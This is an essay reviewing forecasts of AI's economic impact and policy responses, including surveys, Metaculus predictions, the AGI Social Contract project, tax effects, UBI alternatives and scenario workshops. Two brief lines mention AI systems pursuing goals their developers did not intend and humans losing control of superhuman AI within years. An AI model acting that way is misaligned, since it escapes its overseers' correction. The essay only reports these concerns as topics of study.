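The economists' survey is the best check on whether the conference's small, selected group was unusual. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for people who declined to take part. They also surveyed 401 ordinary Americans, 38 superforecasters and 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy. Like the conference participants, every group expected large advances in AI and an economy close to trend, so the conference's mild forecasts were not due to who was invited. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but the median growth forecast was only half a percentage point above the usual 2%.

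The economists were very uncertain about their median forecasts for the rapid scenario. Their 80% range was 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2050 and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. In that scenario, they also expected the richest 10% of Americans to hold 75% of the country's wealth by 2030. Barr put the current share at nearly three-quarters, so the forecast implies hardly any change by then.

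Growth reaches 15% a year in Anthropic's extreme scenario, compared with the economists' 3.5% under rapid progress. The main reason is probably diffusion again. Anthropic's scenario assumes companies adopt the technology quickly, while Karger and colleagues specified only what AI can do and reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. Some economists who reviewed Anthropic's model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

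Anthropic also asked 10,980 Americans in August 2026 what they expected of AI's capabilities and adoption, then ran their answers through the model. The typical answers led to something close to the substantial scenario, and about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. Combining the survey with the model is useful, but the respondents forecast only the inputs, so the economic results still depend on the model.

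The Metaculus forecasts are the closest successor to the conference's questions, although they cover only the US and measure change from 2025. As of December 5, 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) expected 6.7% fewer software developers and 2.1% more physicians by 2030, not far from the conference participants' forecasts of −9% and +6% two years earlier. The range for developers again ran from a large fall (−22%) to a small rise (+5%). The median forecast for labor's share of national income in 2030 was 57.8%. The forecasters were presumably using a broader measure than the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, because on that series 57.8% would be a five-point recovery.

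The two employment forecasts in the table differ by about 1.8 percentage points. This is a rough estimate of how much forecasters think further AI progress will change employment by 2030, because 42 people answered one question and 36 answered the other, and the two groups may have disagreed about other things.

These forecasts have become milder, which surprised me given how fast AI improved in 2026. In the first round, Metaculus reported a forecast that the most vulnerable occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035, with the largest losses among software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives. In December, the average forecast for those three was a 9.6% decline. Perhaps forecasters saw AI improve without the job losses they had expected and concluded that employers adapt slowly. New participants could also explain the shift. Only 15% of US workers used AI daily in May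 2026, and the December median forecast for 2030 was 52%.

### The questions participants wanted answered

Over the two days, participants wrote more than 80 forecasting questions of their own. They covered jobs, inequality, energy and interest rates, as well as tariffs, outsourcing, investment in computing centers, real-world use of AI, autonomous weapons and AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Participants picked five as the most critical to track:

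- What percentage of workers will AI eventually replace end to end?
- What will the world unemployment rate be?
- What will the global labor share of GDP be?
- What will global median income per day be?
- Will AI be able to outperform professional forecasters?

Statistical agencies already estimate unemployment, the labor share and income, but nobody counts the workers whom AI has fully replaced. Counting them would be hard. For example, if a company stops hiring junior accountants and its existing ones retire, AI may have taken over their jobs without the company dismissing anyone. Metaculus doesn't expect to resolve the public version of the question about replaced workers until January 2033.

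The question about forecasters is the closest to being answered. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that AI systems beat the general public and came close to the Metaculus crowd but were still behind professional forecasters. One system had narrowly beaten the median superforecaster in two rounds of the ForecastBench benchmark, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. That test used questions whose answers were already known, and the reviewers worried that some answers had leaked into the system's search results.

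AI has advanced since then. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that AI systems now forecast at the level of superforecasters, based on Metaculus's running comparison of AI systems with its crowd and its professionals. In July 2026, the 207 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* put the chance of this happening in a tournament before 2030 at 98%, citing the strong performance of AI systems in a recent Metaculus Cup. A single tournament win would settle that question, but outperforming professionals in general means beating them repeatedly, including on slow economic questions like the other four, whose answers won't be known for years.

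## Policy proposals and the idea of a social contract after AGI

Most answers to those questions will come too late to help governments prepare, and the conference offered them little guidance. Cheng and colleagues report "a glaring lack of research on concrete AI economic policies". Participants could draw on plenty of work about AI's possible economic effects, but very little about how to respond to them. The organizers also saw an opportunity for experts to agree on what governments should be responsible for once AI does much of the work.

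Their summary names only two responses, UBI and "cooperative labor structures", and recommends neither. It doesn't define the second, but the phrase probably includes worker-owned firms, where workers whose wages fell could still collect part of the profit.

An outside commentator attributes a longer list of proposals to the conference report: a "compute tax" on AI-driven activity to pay for welfare, government spending on retraining, and public ownership of AI. These may come from the participants' raw writing, which could include ideas that only one person suggested. The summary doesn't indicate that the group endorsed them.

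### The AGI Social Contract project

In March 2025, Convergence Analysis named the AGI Social Contract, a project that builds on Threshold 2030, as its largest initiative. A social contract is the implicit agreement on what citizens, employers and governments owe one another. Convergence exaggerated when it said no organization was working on better economic outcomes after AGI, since the project's contributors soon included someone from the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit set up to spread the economic benefits of advanced AI.

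Deric Cheng, who led the conference report, recruited research fellows through FIG, a program that matches part-time researchers with project leads. Each fellow was to spend about twelve weeks on a paper evaluating one concrete policy. Cheng expected the collection to become "the seminal work" in the field immediately, an ambitious goal for twelve-week projects by fellows for whom an economics background was "a big plus" but not required.

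Cheng published the project's founding essay, *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*, on April 10, 2025. It announced a series of essays by economists, lawyers and political thinkers, including Anton Korinek, who later co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, and Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus. Cheng has since become Director of Research at the Windfall Trust. He still leads the project and has guided thirty fellows. In a January 2026 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)*, he discussed a long-term goal of separating economic security from employment altogether.

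### From lost jobs to lost taxes

Cheng's argument starts from a bargain in which people contribute their labor in return for income, security and a stake in the economy. Governments tax their wages to pay for public services.

AGI could break this bargain because it could replace workers outright, where earlier technology mostly made them more productive. Cheng cites estimates that AI could directly replace 30% to 47% of jobs. People usually move between related jobs, so if AI takes over a whole cluster of them at once, they may have nowhere nearby to go. Physical work would last longer, since every additional robot costs money to build and maintain, while another copy of an AI system is cheap. Displaced office workers might then crowd into physical jobs and push down pay there. (Korinek's model, with its rising wages outside cognitive work, points the other way.)

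Income would shift to the owners of capital. Cheng compares this to the "Engels' pause", a period of early industrialization when output per person grew quickly but working-class wages stagnated. Tax revenue from wages would fall just as more people needed help. Cheng concludes that governments will have to redesign taxes and welfare. Cheng does not think any of this is inevitable, because institutions determine who gets the gains.

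The tax step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because people also pay income tax on dividends, interest and profits from selling shares. Cheng notes that income and payroll taxes bring in 84% of US federal revenue and corporate taxes only 9%, but part of that 84% does not depend on wages.

In a hypothetical case with tax rates close to those in US law, an employee costs a company $100,000 a year, of which $27,000 goes to income and payroll taxes. The company replaces the employee with AI that costs almost nothing, and its profit rises by $100,000. It pays 21% of that in corporate tax and distributes the remaining $79,000 to shareholders, who pay 15% tax on it. The government now collects $32,850 ($21,000 + $11,850), up from $27,000.

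If the company keeps the money and its shareholders don't sell, the government gets only the $21,000. It gets less if the company can book the profit in a low-tax country. If competitors buy the same AI and prices fall by the full saving, there is no extra profit to tax. So the danger to public finances is real, but it depends on where the gains end up. Payroll taxes are most at risk because they fall only on wages. In the US, they pay for much of Social Security and Medicare.

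*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) takes a more careful approach. It builds long-term scenarios from different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share, and examines how each scenario would affect US federal debt. Separating these factors is useful because faster growth adds revenue even when a shift toward capital takes some away.

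### Was there ever such a bargain?

One reader objected that Cheng whitewashed history by calling the bargain "centuries-old". Two centuries ago, slavery was legal in much of the United States, and many people in North America had worked as indentured servants. Well into the 1900s, Ford's security men attacked union organizers, and workers died. Cheng agreed completely, replying that the real history was far more complicated and uglier than the essay's version, and that future writing could acknowledge this.

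The concession barely weakens the argument, which requires only that most people now live on wages. If anything, the history makes Cheng's worry more serious. Workers won better terms partly because employers needed them and they could refuse to work, but people whom AI has replaced can't threaten to strike.

That also bears on the objection that societies have always renegotiated their social contracts and AGI would just be the next occasion. This is a fair criticism of the essay's tone, but workers in past renegotiations had leverage because they could withhold their labor, and they might not have that leverage next time.

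Other readers thought Cheng had underestimated AGI. One argued that a society made vastly richer by AI could end poverty with a minuscule fraction of its resources, so somebody would. Another expected humans to stay in control of superhuman AI for less than five years, after which tax policy would hardly matter. The first objection holds only if people do whatever is cheap and good, and the persistence of extreme poverty in a rich world is some reason to doubt that they do. The essay has little to offer anyone who believes the second, because economics can't answer it and they would do better to work on keeping control of AI.

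### Five proposals from the essay

Cheng listed five specific policies among the topics contributors planned to write about. He described each in a sentence at most, leaving most of the design open.

Cheng proposes adapting the global minimum tax for very profitable AI companies that replace local workers. The tax, negotiated through the OECD, is supposed to make large multinationals pay at least 15% on their profits, wherever they book them. But if an American AI company takes over the work of an Indian call center, India loses the tax on those wages, and a minimum rate on the American company's profits doesn't by itself send India any money. To be useful, the revision would have to give some of the revenue to countries where the customers or the displaced workers live.

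**Automation Adjustment Assistance** would copy a US program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, giving people displaced by AI unemployment benefits, retraining and health insurance. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult because the evidence on what causes layoffs is poor. According to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, US employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 layoffs in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Some employers may be blaming AI to hide that they hired too many people during the pandemic. Workers would also have a reason to want their layoffs attributed to AI if those layoffs came with better benefits than others.

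Under the original Windfall Clause proposal, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. Cheng wants a new version for a world where the best AI systems are commodities and countries compete over them. When several companies sell interchangeable systems, none may ever earn enough to trigger its promise, even if AI transforms the economy. A government might also stop a company it regards as a strategic asset from sharing its profits with foreigners.

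**Liability rules for AI agents.** If an AI agent files an incorrect tax return for a manufacturer, a contract between the developer, the accounting firm that used the agent and the manufacturer could determine who pays. Alternatively, the accounting firm could buy insurance, and the insurer would charge more for error-prone agents. Liability would also affect jobs, because a firm that must pay for an agent's mistakes has more reason to keep a person on the work.

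Cheng proposes giving AI agents limited economic rights, modeled on the corporate-style legal status that conference participants also foresaw. It isn't obvious how this would help people who have lost their jobs, and governments would have to decide how to tax the agents' earnings.

Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind, one of the planned contributors, has since co-written a broader policy comparison. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by how much agency they leave people, how well they protect welfare, whether they hold up across scenarios, and how feasible they are. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 interventions in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labor. It favors a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Its ranking deserves some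 caution because the paper uses an "automated, multi-agent" method, which presumably means that AI systems did much of the scoring.

### UBI and its alternatives

A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the state guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone earning $10,000 gets $7,000 for a total of $17,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000. A universal basic income (UBI) of $12,000 with a 50% tax on all earnings also leaves the person earning $10,000 with $17,000. The two differ mainly in administration. UBI sends money to everyone and taxes much of it back, while a negative income tax moves less money but requires the state to know what people earn. Both pay out more, net of tax, when wages fall, without anyone having to prove that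 AI was the cause.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare UBI with three other schemes:

- Universal basic services: the state provides everything people need free of charge, including food and housing, which even the Nordic countries don't do.
- A sovereign wealth fund: the state owns capital and pays out the dividends, as Alaska's fund does.
- Universal basic capital: people receive assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and live off the dividends. The state might limit their right to sell.

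For Trammell and Ho, the main difference between these policies is who controls the capital. Under UBI, citizens control it only through their votes, and they depend on the state being willing to keep paying them and able to keep taxing companies. A sovereign wealth fund also votes as a shareholder and collects its dividends even if a company moves abroad, which avoids part of the tax problem above. Universal basic capital gives individuals the shareholder votes and dividends.

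The case for caring about control is historical. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because industry needed educated workers in cities, who could then organize and strike. If that leverage disappears, the payments might eventually disappear too. Trammell and Ho take this reasoning to an extreme with "kill switches", which would let citizens shut down machines they own, much as workers can withhold labor today. They acknowledge the dangers of building such devices into critical infrastructure.

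They also suggest that UBI could last, because rich countries already support many people whose labor the market values little, especially the elderly. The comparison is limited, since pensioners have usually paid in during their working lives and most taxpayers expect to become pensioners. A permanent majority living on payments from a small group of owners would be new.

People could use a cash UBI to buy shares. Trammell and Ho list three arguments for having the state provide capital instead: many people would save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership could give a few people dangerous political power, and one large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

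### When could AI profits pay for a UBI?

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how capable AI would have to be before its profits could fund a UBI worth 11% of GDP, or around $10,000 per person each year in the US. The model assumes the worst case for workers, in which no new jobs or tasks appear. On that assumption, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as the automation that preceded it.

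The condition behind this result, in the version with competitive markets, is

Θ × (1 − *c*) × *R* ≥ *B* / *Y*

where Θ is the public's share of the income from AI capital, *c* is the fraction lost to operating costs, *R* is the share of GDP that goes to capital in automated work, and *B* / *Y* is the UBI as a share of GDP. Nayebi puts Θ at 15% today. Even with no operating costs, *R* would then have to reach 0.11 / 0.15, or 73% of GDP. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, all capital together gets only about 55%. "Five to six times" sounds close, but the economy it describes is further from today's than anything in that model.

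If the public share rises to 33%, the required *R* drops to a third of GDP, and Nayebi calculates that AI then has to be only three times as productive as earlier automation. That makes taxation or public ownership more promising than waiting for better AI. The gains taper off above a 50% public share, especially if regulatory costs rise.

Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes a UBI easier to fund, because AI companies with little competition earn larger profits for the state to capture. But customers would pay for those profits through higher prices, so UBI recipients would fund part of the benefit themselves.

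AI companies have started to fund and publish work on these questions. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* backs studying and piloting windfall mechanisms, public wealth funds and higher taxes on capital. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also publish in this area, so much of the research on how to share AI's gains now comes from organizations tied to the companies that would have to share them. These organizations have good data and access to economists, but independent researchers should check any conclusion about how heavily to tax AI.

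### The Windfall Trust's workshops

The Windfall Trust has continued the conference's method of working through scenarios. Its founder and chief executive, Adrian Brown, runs it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for AI's economic effects, according to CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*. The trust and two centers at ETH Zurich organized an expert workshop that examined how AI could affect Switzerland's supply of skilled workers, government revenue and social cohesion (RegHorizon, *AI and the Swiss Economy*).

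A larger workshop, held with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that was also represented at Threshold 2030, took place in Washington on July 29 and 30, 2026. *Planning for More Than One Future*, Partnership on AI's report, gives the number of participants as 46, about a third of them from industry. Most of the others came from unions and civil society, so workers' representatives played a much larger part than in Boston.

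Participants worked with two scenarios for 2030. In "Slow", AI progress slows and AI stays concentrated in office work. Contract work and unstable incomes spread, but unemployment never rises enough to force a political response. In "Fast", AI and robotics advance faster than they do now, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go quickly to people who own assets. Unlike the scenarios in Boston, these include economic effects as well as AI capabilities. Because the effects were given, participants could spend their time on what to start doing in 2026 under either scenario rather than on whether AI would cost jobs.

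Participants discussing the US showed relatively strong support for taxing AI-generated wealth (though not for any one method), wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, and much more training through community colleges and apprenticeships. They also favored expanding Medicare and Social Security into universal services that don't depend on having a job, because in "Fast" there might be no time to build new programs. Government ownership stakes in leading AI companies met resistance, which is a problem for any public fund that wants to invest in them. Participants discussing other countries leaned toward open AI models trained on local data, worker protections in public procurement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on AI's effects.

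Looking for actions that make sense in both futures favors modest measures, since anything drastic enough for "Fast" looks excessive in "Slow". Many participants worried that their proposals might not match the scale of the disruption in "Fast".

Some groups proposed triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance and similar programs if conditions got bad enough. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. A trigger tied to the unemployment rate would also never go off in the "Slow" scenario, where the harm is in irregular hours and pay. A trigger for that scenario would need better metrics, which the conference also called for.

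In July 2026, over 200 experts, including 15 Nobel laureates and staff from three leading AI companies, called for urgent work on policies and institutions (Reuters, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact*, 2026). The Windfall Trust has compiled an atlas of policy options, but it concedes in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* that there is still "no clear playbook" for a large disruption and that few policymakers are developing specific responses. After the Washington workshop, the trust planned to publish a fuller report on the two scenarios in fall 2026, and Partnership on AI planned to turn the most promising proposals into recommendations by the end of the year.
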